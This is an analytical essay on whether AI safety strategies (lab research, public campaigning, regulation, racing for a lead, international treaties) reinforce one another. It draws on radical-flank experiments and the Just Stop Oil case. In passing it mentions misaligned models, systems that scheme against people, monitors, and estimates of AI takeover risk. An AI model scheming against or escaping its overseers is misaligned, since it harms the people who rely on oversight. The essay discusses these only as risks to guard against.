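# Do AI Safety Strategies Help One Another? The Claimed Synergies and the Evidence

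## AI safety strategies and what it means for them to complement each other

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, either because people misuse it or because the systems pursue aims their makers never intended. People working on it follow different strategies. Some do research inside the companies that build the most capable systems, and some campaign against those companies. Others draft laws, try to keep their own country or firm ahead of less careful rivals, or work towards a treaty. Many of them believe these efforts strengthen one another. For instance, campaigners make it easier for a company's safety staff to ask for more, and the methods those staff develop give legislators something specific to require. If that is right, there is a case for funding several strategies together, and campaigners have reason to welcome the insiders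 they criticise. Some of the effort is wasted or even harmful if the strategies instead get in each other's way.

### Five strategies

Some safety work happens inside companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their staff train models to behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities before release, and build monitors for the cases where training fails. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes a plan for the possibility that the company will build a misaligned model (one with aims its makers did not intend). The plan gives top priority to safeguards that would let staff notice and correct the mistake. Staff can study unreleased models that almost nobody outside the company can access, but they need their employer's consent for nearly everything they do.

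People without that access use public pressure through protests, open letters, campaigns and press work. Holly Elmore, who moved from animal advocacy to AI in 2023, campaigns for a global, indefinite pause on frontier models (the most capable at any given time) until it is safe to continue. She wants companies to have to show that their products are safe, rather than the public having to show that they are dangerous.

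Regulation can make a safety measure a legal requirement. US senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have introduced a bill that would require developers to have frontier systems evaluated before deployment and would penalize those who refuse. The evaluations would test for signs that people could lose control of a system or that it schemes against them.

Keeping a lead means staying ahead of rivals who would take less care. The United States does a version of this with China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes American policy as letting OpenAI and Anthropic push ahead at full speed while making some attempt to deny China advanced chips. The safety argument for a lead is that it gives its holder room to slow down, so it improves safety only if the holder is willing to do so. *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*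 considers a case where a responsible company has the lead and its leadership will make large sacrifices to reduce the danger, such as accepting a delay of several months.

An international agreement would slow all AI developers at once. The fullest recent proposal is *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the group's Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the aim as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a race. The deal depends on each side being able to check that the other is complying, and Mowshowitz lists joint control of the chip supply and audits of every data centre as ways to do this.

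### Inside game, outside game and the Overton window

Campaigners divide such work into an inside game and an outside game. The inside game is work for safety from within a company or government, or through trusted private contact with its decision makers. The outside game is public pressure from people who lack such access. The distinction depends on access rather than tone, so a polite petitioner without access is still playing the outside game. One organisation can play both games. The Humane League, an animal charity, negotiates welfare commitments with food companies and also protests against them.

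What an insider can obtain depends on what politicians can support without endangering their re-election, and people in the field describe this limit with a term from American think-tank politics, the "Overton window". Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea of a window of political possibilities in the mid-1990s. Russell (2006) compares the possible policies on an issue to marks on an upright yardstick, running from one extreme to the other. A politician who wants to win the next election can support only the policies within one stretch of the yardstick, and voters' ideas determine where that stretch lies. Overton's own example was schooling in Michigan. In the 1980s a politician there could propose small changes to home-schooling rules but could not seriously contemplate charter schools. Twenty years later charter schools were well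 established, and a politician would have been unwise to try to take such freedoms away.

Both edges of the window had moved, which matters for the synergy claim. The Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025) says that a window can shift, expand or contract. Pressure that expands the window gives insiders new options while keeping the old ones acceptable. Pressure that shifts it may rule out some of the old ones, such as a modest voluntary pledge that now looks like an evasion. Russell also describes think tanks moving the window through research, education and argument. The claim that an extreme demand can pull the window towards itself is a different one and needs its own evidence.

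Sociologists call the people making extreme demands a radical flank. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, define it as a distinct group within a movement whose agenda or tactics are perceptibly more radical than those of the rest. The radical flank effect is the change in support for the moderates that the radicals cause, positive if support rises and negative if it falls. Either is plausible beforehand, because an audience may find the moderates reasonable by contrast, or it may lump everyone together and blame the moderates for what the radicals say and do. In AI, campaigners for a worldwide halt could be the radical flank of a movement whose moderates ask for mandatory testing.

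### Complements, substitutes and obstruction

Economists call two activities complements when doing more of one increases the returns from doing more of the other, a definition that *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on organisations, takes from Paul Milgrom and John Roberts. An invented example shows how to apply it. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 10% if nobody does lab safety work and nobody applies public pressure. With lab work alone it is 20%, and with pressure alone 15%. By itself, then, lab work is worth 10 points and pressure 5. If neither changed the value of the other, the two together would give 10 + 10 + 5 = 25%. The interaction term measures how far the real figure lies from that:

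(both) − (lab work only) − (pressure only) + (neither)

Medical statisticians use the same expression for trials that give patients one treatment, the other, both or neither. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, write it as p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, where each p is the rate of some event in one of the four groups. If the first three rates are fixed, the value of the expression depends only on the fourth.

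| Chance with both | Interaction term | What pressure adds to lab work | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | +10 | +15 | Complements |
| 28% | +3 | +8 | Complements, if one counts in points |
| 22% | −3 | +2 | Substitutes, though both help |
| 18% | −7 | −2 | Pressure obstructs lab work |

If the two strategies together reach 35%, pressure adds 15 points alongside lab work but only 5 alone, and lab work adds 20 points alongside pressure but only 10 alone. Each gains 10 points from the other, and the two gains are always equal, whichever strategy is treated as the addition. If together they reach only 22%, they are substitutes, because each adds less alongside the other than it does alone. Pressure then adds 2 points instead of 5, and lab work adds 7 instead of 10. Both still help, so a person with enough money for both should probably fund both.

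Obstruction is different in kind because it has a direction, so one strategy can obstruct another without being obstructed by it. At 18%, the campaign has made things worse than lab work alone would have (20%), although the lab work has still improved on what pressure alone would have achieved (15%). Obstruction can also occur when the term is positive. Suppose pressure alone cut the chance from 10% to 6%, lab work alone still gave 20%, and both together gave 18%. The term would be 18 − 20 − 6 + 10 = +2. The two would formally be complements because lab work would reduce the damage done by pressure, but the campaign would still be a mistake because it would lower the chance from 20% to 18%.

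In the 28% row, whether the two strategies complement each other depends on the scale. Lab work alone doubles the chance of success and pressure alone multiplies it by 1.5, so multiplying the proportions gives an expected 10% × 2 × 1.5 = 30% for the pair, and 28% is a shortfall. Multiplying the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) instead gives 28.4%. It is also reasonable to count failures. Lab work alone cuts the chance of failure from 90% to 80%, and pressure alone cuts it to 85%. If the two act like independent safety barriers, failure falls to 90% × (80/90) × (85/90), or 75.6%. The expected chance of success is then 24.4%, so 28% is more than expected. The scale matters in the same way for any combined result between 24.4% and 30%.

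Interactions generally depend on the scale used to measure them. Walter and Belo point out that the absence of an interaction on one scale implies an interaction on another. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* adds that the size of an interaction may have no meaningful causal interpretation. The pattern at 28%, more than additive but less than multiplicative, is one of ten standard types listed in *Power for tests of interaction*, a study of how easily researchers can detect interactions. The additive scale is the sensible one for a funder or a volunteer, who needs to know how much a campaign adds to the chance of things going well. But a synergy that disappears when the scale changes is weak. The verdicts at 35% and 22% hold on all four scales.

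### Three claims that people run together

Two strategies can be compatible, and both useful, without each raising the value of the other. Strategies are compatible if people can pursue them side by side without either undermining the other. *AI Safety Strategies Landscape* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2024) describes one strategy that keeps the most dangerous models behind interfaces where the developer can monitor their use, and another that favours open release and strong defences everywhere. Nobody can apply both to the same model, so not every pair is compatible. Compatible strategies are both useful if each adds something while the other is under way. The strategies in the 22% row meet both conditions but are still substitutes. Only a positive interaction term shows that each strategy makes the other more valuable.

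Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, has estimated how the risk of an AI takeover depends on political will. His estimates are easy to misread on whether safety strategies complement each other. He put the risk at about 45% in his Plan D, which is roughly the present world, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place. He put it at about 7% in Plan A, which has a strong international agreement, real enforcement and a slowdown. He has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19%, which is still 26 points lower than the figure for Plan D.

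These are one forecaster's judgements. Even taken at face value, they give only the effect of moving from one political world to another, and a large effect from one factor is no evidence of an interaction. Measuring an interaction would also require estimates of the risk in both worlds without the technical safety work. Suppose removing that work added 10 points of risk in each world, for 55% under Plan D and 17% under Plan A. Political will would then reduce risk by 38 points with or without the research, and the interaction term would be zero. Suppose instead that removing it added 10 points under Plan D and 30 under Plan A, for 55% and 37%. Political will would then reduce risk by 18 points without the research and 38 with it, an interaction term of +20. Greenblatt's estimates are consistent with both cases. The second has a plausible mechanism, since an agreement provides more time and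 that time is more useful to people who have research to do, but the estimates do not test it. Plan A also combines a treaty, a slowdown and stronger enforcement, so the estimates do not show how much each contributes.

### The case for complementarity

Elmore argued in 2023 that concern about AI catastrophe had long been too strange for politics, so the people who held it went into technical research and quiet policy work, where they could get a hearing. Once ChatGPT made the subject respectable, she argued, public campaigning (the "outside game") became viable, but almost nobody was doing it. This neglect is a good reason to expect the first campaigners to achieve a lot, but it would be just as good a reason if campaigning and the quieter work had no effect on each other.

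Her other arguments do concern interaction. In each, the insider gets more because the outsider is there. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that was then testing companies' models, depended on those companies for access. Elmore suggested that enough public suspicion would give it bargaining power, because the companies would beg for the tests to relieve pressure from the government and the public. She compared this to farming, where companies are more willing to make voluntary welfare commitments to a negotiator when the alternative is an activist breaking into their sheds at night with a camera. She also argued that a loud demand for a pause shifts the Overton window, making licensing or mandatory testing look moderate. Finally, she proposed a division of labour in which campaigners supply the aim of a law and specialists its detailed wording.

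She also described how the games could damage each other. Most people do not find it natural to help build a dangerous technology in order to protect others from it. When safety advocates take jobs at AI companies, the public may conclude that the danger is small or that the advocates are insincere, which weakens the campaigners' message. Her critics worried that public pressure could damage inside work. One asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the 2023 open letter on the risk of extinction if protests had begun half a year earlier. Elmore's historical cases, including abolition, women's suffrage and the temperance movement, are examples of successful advocacy. They are much better evidence that pressure is useful than that it makes inside work more valuable.

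Writers who favour a portfolio of strategies reach a similar recommendation by a different argument. Charbel-Raphaël doubts that a simple solution exists and compares AI with climate change, which calls for a range of very different measures. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* criticises a Google plan for depending on eight conditions, because the plan can fail if any one of them does. (Eight independent conditions, each 90% likely, would all hold only 43% of the time.) The essay recommends plans that include alternatives in case a condition fails. Others stress how uncertain the politics are, since a treaty to pause development may be a good option in some futures but unavailable if the United States and China are at war.

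These are sound reasons for variety, but they amount to insurance against a strategy failing, and insurance tends to make strategies substitutes. Suppose there are two independent routes to safety, and each works 30% of the time if pursued and never otherwise. Pursuing one gives a 30% chance of safety and pursuing both gives 51%, so the interaction term is 51 − 30 − 30 + 0 = −9. The term is negative because sometimes both routes succeed, making one of them unnecessary. If the two routes would never both work, the term is zero.

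Complementarity comes from the opposite structure, where success needs several things at once. Suppose a good outcome requires both a workable safety method and the political will to impose it. Lab work raises the chance of the method from 20% to 50%, and pressure does the same for the will. The chance of a good outcome is then 4% with neither strategy, 10% with either one alone, and 25% with both, so the interaction term is +9 percentage points. Elmore's spirit and letter of the law have this structure. I suspect much of the disagreement about synergy is about whether the strategies are alternative routes to success or each supply something success requires.

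### What evidence would test it

The cleanest test is an experiment that varies one strategy while holding the other fixed. Simpson and colleagues used this design to study opinion. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and agenda the researchers had made either moderate or radical, and then all read the same description of a second, moderate group. Any difference in support for the second group must therefore come from what they had read about the first. Such experiments measure survey answers given minutes after reading, and researchers cannot extend them to real strategies by randomly assigning protests to AI companies or treaties to governments.

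Even where experiments are possible, interactions are hard to detect. With four equal groups, the standard error of the interaction term is twice that of a strategy's average effect. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many people, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. Muralidharan, Romero and Wüthrich (2025), in *Factorial Designs, Model Selection, and (Incorrect) Inference in Randomized Experiments*, looked at 27 experiments with several treatments in five leading economics journals and found that 19 used an analysis that ignores interactions. They also warn that a significant interaction found in an underpowered experiment is likely to be greatly overestimated. In one comparison of replications, about half of the main effects replicated, but only about a fifth of the interactions did.

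Documents are another source of evidence. A researcher can trace a demand from an open letter to a company's policy and then to a statute, or find text from a frontier safety framework (a company's published account of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) in a later law. Matching words and dates can show that an idea passed from one document to another, and in which direction. But they cannot show that the law would have been weaker without that influence, and both documents may have drawn on the same earlier source. Testimony has its own biases, because campaigners like to claim victories and officials seldom like to admit that a protest influenced them.

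Before-and-after comparisons come closer to showing what would have happened otherwise, but in AI too much happens at once. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. An open letter calling for a six-month pause followed in March 2023, the heads of the leading labs signed a statement on extinction risk in May, and Britain held an international summit in November. Any change in politicians' attitudes over that year could have come from ChatGPT, outside pressure or insiders' warnings. A comparison group helps, such as a similar legislature that the campaigners did not target. To find out whether outside pressure and insiders' work interact, researchers need to compare the effect of pressure where insiders were at work with its effect where they were not.

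Strategies can also occur together without helping one another. Public fear of AI, for example, may lead to both large protests and strict laws in the same country. Radicals may adopt harsher tactics because the moderates are already winning, as Simpson and colleagues note, and an observer could then wrongly credit the radicals with the success. *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* shows that several common ways of inferring complementarity from organisations' choices are biased under plausible conditions. The bias can run in either direction, so lowering every estimate by a standard amount would not correct it.

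Nobody can yet observe whether the arrival of advanced AI has gone well, and Charbel-Raphaël notes that safety work lacks clear feedback even on its own progress. Researchers therefore measure intermediate steps, such as support in a survey, a company's pledge or a clause in a bill. They then need a further argument to connect each step with what the labs do. The experiments closest to the right design are about animal rights and climate activists, whom the public has had decades to get used to.

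## Whether radical activists raise support for moderate ones

### Contrast and assimilation

Two processes, which psychologists call contrast and assimilation, could produce a radical flank effect. Moderates gain support through contrast when they look mild beside the radicals, and lose it through assimilation when the public's impression of the radicals carries over to them. Both can happen in the same person, in which case a survey measures only the net result.

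The idea of a radical flank came from studies of real movements. The political scientist Jo Freeman wrote in 1975 about the American women's movement, where radical groups made other feminists look respectable. The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in a 1984 paper on the funding of civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970, which Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes as a study of donations to the seven major ones. According to Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest, Haines found no white backlash and concluded that the presence of more radical Black organisations led white donors to give more to moderate ones such as the NAACP.

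The radicals in that account include Martin Luther King's Southern Christian Leadership Conference, which was nonviolent but more confrontational than the NAACP, so "radical" is a relative term. Donations are in one way better evidence than survey answers, because donors give up money. But civil rights were in the news for many reasons in those years, and people who wanted to help may have sent money to the best-known organisation regardless of what the radicals did.

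Later studies of real movements have had mixed results. *The Radical Flank* (Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, 2024) reviews several. In one, conservatives gave more support to the main policy goals of Black Lives Matter if a mix of peaceful and violent protests had taken place nearby. In another, the Green Party won fewer votes near places where activists had sabotaged property. An unexpected riot in Barcelona reduced support for the movement against austerity, while a study by Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock found no significant effect of armed groups on the success of nonviolent campaigns. These studies measured different outcomes in different countries, and none of the researchers could choose which movements had a radical flank.

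### Tactics and agendas varied separately

In an experiment, researchers can choose how radical a group appears. Simpson and colleagues ran one experiment on animal rights with 1,116 participants and another on climate change with 1,656. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate one. The researchers independently varied whether the first group's agenda and tactics were radical, which gave four versions of its description.

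In the animal rights experiment, the moderate agenda was better conditions on factory farms and less meat eating, and the radical one was an end to all human use of animals for food. Moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while radical tactics included blocking traffic, pouring blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and in some cases advocating violence against farmers. In the climate experiment, the first group's agenda was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its tactics were either peaceful marches or damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

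| First group's tactics | First group's agenda | Support for the moderates, animal rights (1–7) | Support for the moderates, climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | 4.90 | 68.44 |
| Radical | Moderate | 5.32 | 73.52 |
| Moderate | Radical | 5.12 | 70.19 |
| Radical | Radical | 5.17 | 72.80 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderates. Averaged over both agendas, that support was 5.25 when the first group used radical tactics and 5.01 when it did not. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73.15 and 69.31. Both differences are statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. A randomly chosen participant who had read about radical tactics would have about a 54% chance of being more supportive than a randomly chosen participant who had not.

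The participants' other answers fit the contrast explanation. After reading about radical tactics, they rated the moderates' own tactics as less radical (14.94 against 19.14 in the climate experiment) and identified with the moderates more (59.02 against 53.78). Simpson and colleagues only measured these perceptions, so people may also have identified with the group because they supported it. There was also slight evidence of assimilation, because the remaining effect of radical tactics on support was negative once the researchers accounted for how popular participants thought the moderates were.

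A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, although participants recognized it as radical. They rated the radical animal rights agenda 5.48 for radicalness, compared with 3.18 for the moderate version, and the radical climate agenda 66, compared with 40. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its tactics than by its agenda, because tactics are things the group has actually done, whereas groups write mission statements to make a good impression. The finding about agendas is the most important one for AI, where the campaigners' claim is mostly about radical demands.

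The experiments give little support to the claim that radical demands help moderates, but for lawful groups they don't rule out a small benefit. The closest comparison for lawful groups is between the two versions in which the first group used moderate tactics. When that group had a radical agenda, support for the moderates was 0.22 points higher in the animal rights experiment, almost as much as the headline effect of tactics, and 1.75 points higher in the climate experiment. If the four versions had equal numbers of readers, the 95% confidence intervals run from about −0.07 to +0.5 and from −2 to +5.5. Both intervals include zero, but also effects as large as that of tactics. The average effect of agenda is nearer zero because a radical agenda was associated with slightly less support for the moderates when the tactics were also radical.

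Two features of the design limit what it can show about a real movement. Participants read about one group straight after the other, which Simpson and colleagues warn favours contrast. With more time in between, people might be more likely to extend their view of the radicals to the moderates. The experiments also compared a radical first group only with a moderate one, not with having no first group at all. They therefore measured the effect of making an existing group more radical, whereas a donor deciding whether to fund a new radical campaign would want to know the effect of adding one.

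### Attempts to find the effect again

Dasch and colleagues designed their two experiments before they knew Simpson's results. Each participant read an invented newspaper article about a larger group and a smaller one. Either both groups were peaceful, both were violent, or one was peaceful and the other violent. The article described a peaceful or violent group in the same words whichever group appeared beside it. The experiments varied only tactics, so they did not test the effect of demands.

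The British experiment (485 people) concerned a university that planned to serve less sustainable food at its events. When the smaller group was violent, support for the peaceful group was 4.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.36 when both were peaceful. The difference is half a standard deviation, more than three times the effect Simpson and colleagues found. Support for the violent group was not significantly lower when the other group was peaceful. In the American experiment (455 people), about a campaign against fracking, the pattern reversed. Support for the peaceful group was 3.83 when the other group was violent and 3.56 when both were peaceful, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Support for the violent group was 1.91 when the other group was peaceful, compared with 2.70 when both were violent.

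One possible reason, according to Dasch and colleagues, is that the American article said the two groups had split from a single movement over tactics, while the British article gave no such history. But the countries, causes and kinds of violence also differed, so the comparison cannot show whether this was the reason. In an additional analysis that adjusted for each participant's rating of the other group, the moderates gained and the radicals lost in both experiments. This result calls for caution because the article participants read had itself changed those ratings.

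A later attempt to repeat the British result failed. Kane (2025), in *Replication of The Radical Flank*, gave the same story to 127 Americans and found a difference in support for the peaceful group of only 0.03 standard deviations (95% interval roughly −0.3 to +0.4). This makes an effect of 0.5 unlikely, at least among Americans, but is compatible with Simpson's 0.14. A study of this size would detect an effect of 0.14 only about one time in eight. Detecting it four times in five would require around 1,600 people.

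The French experiment in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* is a more serious challenge because it had a nationally representative sample of 8,001 people. Participants read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure, or were in a control group. The extreme protests did not detectably raise support for a more moderate climate group. If the five conditions were equal in size, each had about 1,600 people, and a comparison between two of them would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.14. This suggests that the positive effect is not general, though differences in country, wording or procedure could also explain the result.

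Whether a radical group raises support for a moderate one may depend partly on what the moderates say about the radicals. In *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, a radical flank raised support for a moderate climate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. People then saw the moderates as less radical and identified with them more, which is the sequence Simpson and colleagues proposed. But in Simpson's experiments the moderates gained support without saying anything about the radicals, so distancing is not always necessary.

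A 2025 systematic review by Chamberlain and Madsen, summarised in Climate Matters' *Study of the month*, found that radical groups can strengthen or weaken moderate ones and that studies rarely find no change. A negative effect seems more likely when the radicals are violent. In the experiments above, however, moderates gained from comparison with people who threw stones or injured a security guard. The shortage of null results may partly reflect which studies journals publish, since the French experiment appeared as a preprint and Kane's replication as a web page.

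The experiments make it plausible that radical tactics slightly raise support for moderate groups in some settings, but they do not show that this happens in general. An estimate near Simpson's 0.14 is a better guide to the size of the effect than the British 0.50, and even 0.14 may be too high for a country like France.

### What radicals lose, and whether the cause loses too

The evidence that radical tactics reduce support for the groups that use them is much stronger. *The activist's dilemma* (2020) reports six experiments by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. In all six, participants gave less support to movements whose protests were highly disruptive or harmful to others. Participants' own politics made little difference. Nittle (2021) reports in *The Activist's Dilemma* that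 conservatives became less supportive of the anti-abortion movement after reading about activists blocking the entrance of an abortion clinic.

In Simpson's animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered support for the group that used them by 0.95 points and raised support for the moderates by 0.24. A radical agenda lowered support for its group by 1.93 points and did not significantly raise support for the moderates. Radical tactics could still be worthwhile, despite losing four points for every point gained, if the moderates are the ones who negotiate with the government and the radicals' popularity matters little. But activists do not seem to be deliberately sacrificing their own popularity when they choose radical tactics. Nittle describes a pilot study in which 114 of 121 activists were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. They believed it would win public support for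 their cause.

The evidence is less clear on whether extreme protest harms the cause itself. In five of the six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, extreme protest also lowered support for the movement's central aim. The French participants became less willing to back policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and their support fell further when the protest was more extreme. However, Simpson and colleagues found no sign that radical tactics reduced support for climate policy.

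Other European studies mostly agree with Simpson on this point. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025), in *Worth the Risk?*, had Germans read about climate activists who either demonstrated in a park beside the transport ministry or blocked the street next to it. The blockade lowered support for the activists' actions but not for their demands. The participants were volunteers recruited online, two thirds of them men, so the result may not hold for Germans generally. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protesters alienated people, but there was no evidence that they damaged the wider climate movement. Clara Vandeweerdt (University of Copenhagen, 2025) had people read news of a motorway blockade or an interrupted snooker match, and their concern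 about climate change stayed the same.

Most people already have an opinion about climate change, which may be why one protest seldom changes it. Opinions about AI regulation are newer, so they could be easier to move in either direction.

### Just Stop Oil

No survey experiment reproduces the way real campaigns reach people, over months and through hostile newspapers. The best-documented recent case is Just Stop Oil, a British group founded in 2022 that disrupted roads, museums and sports events to demand an end to new oil, gas and coal projects. From 7 to 11 November 2022, its members blocked the M25, the motorway around London, by climbing the gantries above it. Social Change Lab surveyed the public before the protest and 1,415 of the same people afterwards. The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental organisation, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

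That rise is weak evidence on its own, because the UN climate summit COP27 began the day before the blockade and was in the news throughout. The researchers therefore looked at differences between individuals. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil rose more also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth. This is still a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people to hear more about the blockade. Anyone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have seen more stories about both the protest and the summit.

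Social Change Lab answers that summit coverage should also have raised support for climate policy among these people, yet rising awareness of Just Stop Oil was not significantly associated with policy support. This answer is partly convincing, but the coverage could have warmed some people to environmental charities that fortnight without changing their already settled views on policy. The surveys also asked about the two organisations back to back, which the researchers acknowledge may have increased the contrast between them.

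Even if the link is causal, it is small. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, and each extra point of awareness was associated with 0.09 points more support for Friends of the Earth. Multiplying the two gives about 0.02 points, roughly a third of the 0.06-point rise in average support, so most of that rise would have had some other cause.

*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) examines the wider campaign. The researchers found that the group got far more press attention than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth. Articles mentioning oil and gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, after a rise in articles about Just Stop Oil, and both main parties took public positions on licensing. Berglund and colleagues conclude that the campaign helped to make licensing a political issue, although they cannot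 say whether the parties would have taken different positions without it.

The media attention did not communicate Just Stop Oil's message well. Only about 14% of articles on the group mentioned licences. In a survey of 250 people, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could describe its demand reasonably accurately. The *Daily Mail* used the word "eco-zealots" in 792 of its 2,506 articles on the group. Such coverage is a further reason to be careful with the experiments, whose participants read neutral descriptions. *Do Words Matter* (2026) notes that real coverage of climate activism is often evaluative or biased.

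Just Stop Oil combined radical tactics with a fairly moderate agenda, since the Labour Party also wanted to stop new licences. In both of Simpson's experiments, that combination produced the highest support for the moderates. In British politics, it also gave opponents a way to attack Labour, which Grant Shapps, the Conservative energy secretary, called the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". Simpson and colleagues had warned that opponents might try to cancel a positive flank effect by persuading the public that radicals and moderates are a single group.

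Public opinion moved against a ban on new licences between May and July 2023, but had moved back by February 2025. Berglund and colleagues think the government's arguments about energy security are more likely to have caused the initial change than the protests, because it came mainly from Conservative voters and few people knew what Just Stop Oil wanted.

Just Stop Oil's campaign may also have made protest riskier for others. In 2023, only 29% of the public thought prison was the right punishment for non-violent disruption such as blocking a road. A year later, courts sentenced five of the group's activists to between four and five years, and most people approved when a survey asked specifically about the group's sentences. Politicians also cited the group when they argued for wider police powers. But 63% of the public had already backed new offences for tactics such as road-blocking in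 February 2022, before the group became known, so Berglund and colleagues call its effect on repression ambiguous. Laws on protest apply to moderates too, and Dasch and colleagues cite research linking radical flanks to more repression of both moderates and radicals.

### Lawful campaigns for a halt to AI

Campaigners who use placards and petitions to seek a worldwide halt to frontier AI have a radical agenda but moderate tactics, the reverse of Just Stop Oil. Holly Elmore argues that a loud demand for a pause makes licensing or mandatory testing look moderate. Her argument concerns agendas, and in Simpson's experiments a radical agenda did not significantly raise support for moderates. One can conclude from the figures for lawful groups only that a small benefit remains possible.

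Some evidence from outside the laboratory is more favourable to Elmore. Dasch and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, who found that a radical campaign against fossil fuels positively influenced how the media framed the climate debate. The campaign asked universities and other investors to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies, a radical demand made by lawful means. Media framing is closer to what Elmore has in mind than support for an organisation is. But a study of one campaign cannot separate the campaign's influence from everything else that was changing the debate.

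The experiments suggest that a lawful campaign would do little for moderates by turning to disruption. When the first group already had a radical agenda, adding radical tactics raised support for the moderates by 0.05 points in the animal rights experiment and by 2.6 points out of 100 in the climate one. The campaigners themselves would probably lose much more support than the moderates gained. Violence against AI companies or their staff would be riskier still, because the review found that violence makes a negative flank effect more likely.

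Contrast also needs an audience that knows both groups. Friends of the Earth was already familiar to the British public, and 87% had heard of Just Stop Oil before the motorway blockade. Social Change Lab thinks the effect may work best in large movements where people can easily tell the factions apart. Many of the moderates in AI safety are company researchers and policy analysts whom most voters have never heard of. An experimenter can describe the moderates to every participant, but a campaign cannot. Assimilation does not require prior knowledge of the moderates. Someone who first heard about AI safety through a protest may, months later, hear a researcher on the radio and assume that the researcher wants the same thing as the protesters.

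If the Austrian result carries over, moderates can reduce that risk by saying publicly where they disagree with the campaigners. A safety researcher who favours mandatory testing over a halt would only need to describe that disagreement honestly. Doing so may still make it harder for the researcher and the campaigners to work together. The experiment did not measure this effect.

The evidence above concerns public support for moderate groups, which is different from an official's freedom to act. A minister considering mandatory testing needs to know whether voters will accept the policy, and the findings on policy support are less encouraging than those on support for groups. Simpson and colleagues found that radical tactics did not reduce policy support, Social Change Lab found no significant link in either direction, and the French researchers found a loss. The minister also has to consider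 how opponents will respond. The Conservatives used Just Stop Oil to attack Labour's policy on licences, even though that policy was within the ordinary range of British politics.

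## Whether outside pressure has widened the options open to lab staff and policymakers

Outside pressure can widen an official's options only if several things happen in turn. Campaigners make a demand, and people in power hear it often enough that it stops sounding strange. A milder proposal then becomes safe to make, because the person making it no longer looks like the extremist. Finally, someone with the authority to act makes that proposal. Any of these steps can fail. A minister may get used to hearing about a ban on superintelligence but still think that mandatory testing would lose votes, or may feel free to propose testing but not want to.

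Campaigners sometimes also get a milder law by threatening a stricter one. In 2018 California's legislature passed a consumer privacy law in about a week to keep a tougher version off the ballot. The threat could work even if legislators thought the tougher version unreasonable, because they only had to believe that voters might pass it. People who want a halt to AI can seldom make such a threat, so they depend more on changing what sounds reasonable.

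The main campaign groups work in very different ways. ControlAI, a non-profit that began its lobbying in Britain, briefs legislators one at a time about the risk of extinction and asks them to take a public position. PauseAI organises volunteers in many countries to protest and to write to politicians in favour of an international pause. Stop AI, a smaller group around San Francisco, wants a permanent ban and has blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices. ControlAI is hard to classify as playing either the inside or the outside game, because it started with no contacts in Parliament but has achieved most of its results there through private meetings.

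### What politicians say in private and in public

Nate Soares, president of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks advocates underestimate how much politicians are ready to hear. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that people who fear AI should say so plainly, because listeners notice a speaker's embarrassment. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest warning the other guests dared to give was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe everyone out, and that this could start in as little as three years.

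Soares's main evidence is the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is a striking response to a book with that title, but the sample is very small. Even if it had been random, the true rate of strong approval could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. Soares also acknowledges other selection effects, saying that cold emails to celebrities mostly failed and that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment.

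The endorsements suggest that the Overton window was already wider than many advocates had assumed. That is a good reason to speak frankly, but it doesn't show that a radical demand makes a moderate one safer. The response from Congress was also less encouraging. Some members praised the book in private but would not do so in public, so the window was still closed for them in mid-2025.

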